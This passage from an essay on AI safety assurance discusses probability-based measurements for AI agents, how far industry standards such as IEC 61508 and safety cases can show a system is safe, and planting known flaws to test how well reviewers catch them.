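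Gutfraind and Bier expect probabilities to become more useful, and perhaps more cost-effective, as data accumulates. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes suitable measurements for AI agents, including how often an agent takes an unsafe action, whether it waits for confirmation, and whether a person can interrupt it. Probabilities are easier to estimate for driving than for an online chatbot, because a fleet drives for many hours and most road users are not trying to make it fail.

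### What agreement among experts can establish

A standard is good evidence of accepted practice. According to the foreword to the draft of IEC 61508's fourth part, the IEC's technical decisions express, as nearly as possible, "an international consensus of opinion". The IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies, so a certificate means that an assessor judged a company to have followed the agreed practice. This is valuable because committees collect lessons from many accidents, and a reviewer can use a standard to quickly see that a developer has skipped a step.

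British nuclear regulators adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other industries followed after disasters of their own. Habli and colleagues recommend safety cases but acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that they prevent accidents. People adopt them because they look reasonable. A safety case can also become mere paperwork, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft and its crew over Afghanistan in 2006.

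A direct test of a standard would compare accident rates between similar systems built with and without it. Severe accidents are too rare for this to work quickly, and companies that follow standards probably differ from others in many other ways. Committees also have very little experience with generative AI in direct control of a vehicle or a treatment. Alexander notes that engineers have almost none of the usual guarantees for such uses, and thinks that adopting them should take a long time.

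Researchers could get evidence about reviewers sooner by planting known flaws in safety cases, such as the taxi company's assumption about staged scenes, and counting how many the reviewers find. If experienced reviewers often missed that flaw, their approval of a real case would deserve less weight.
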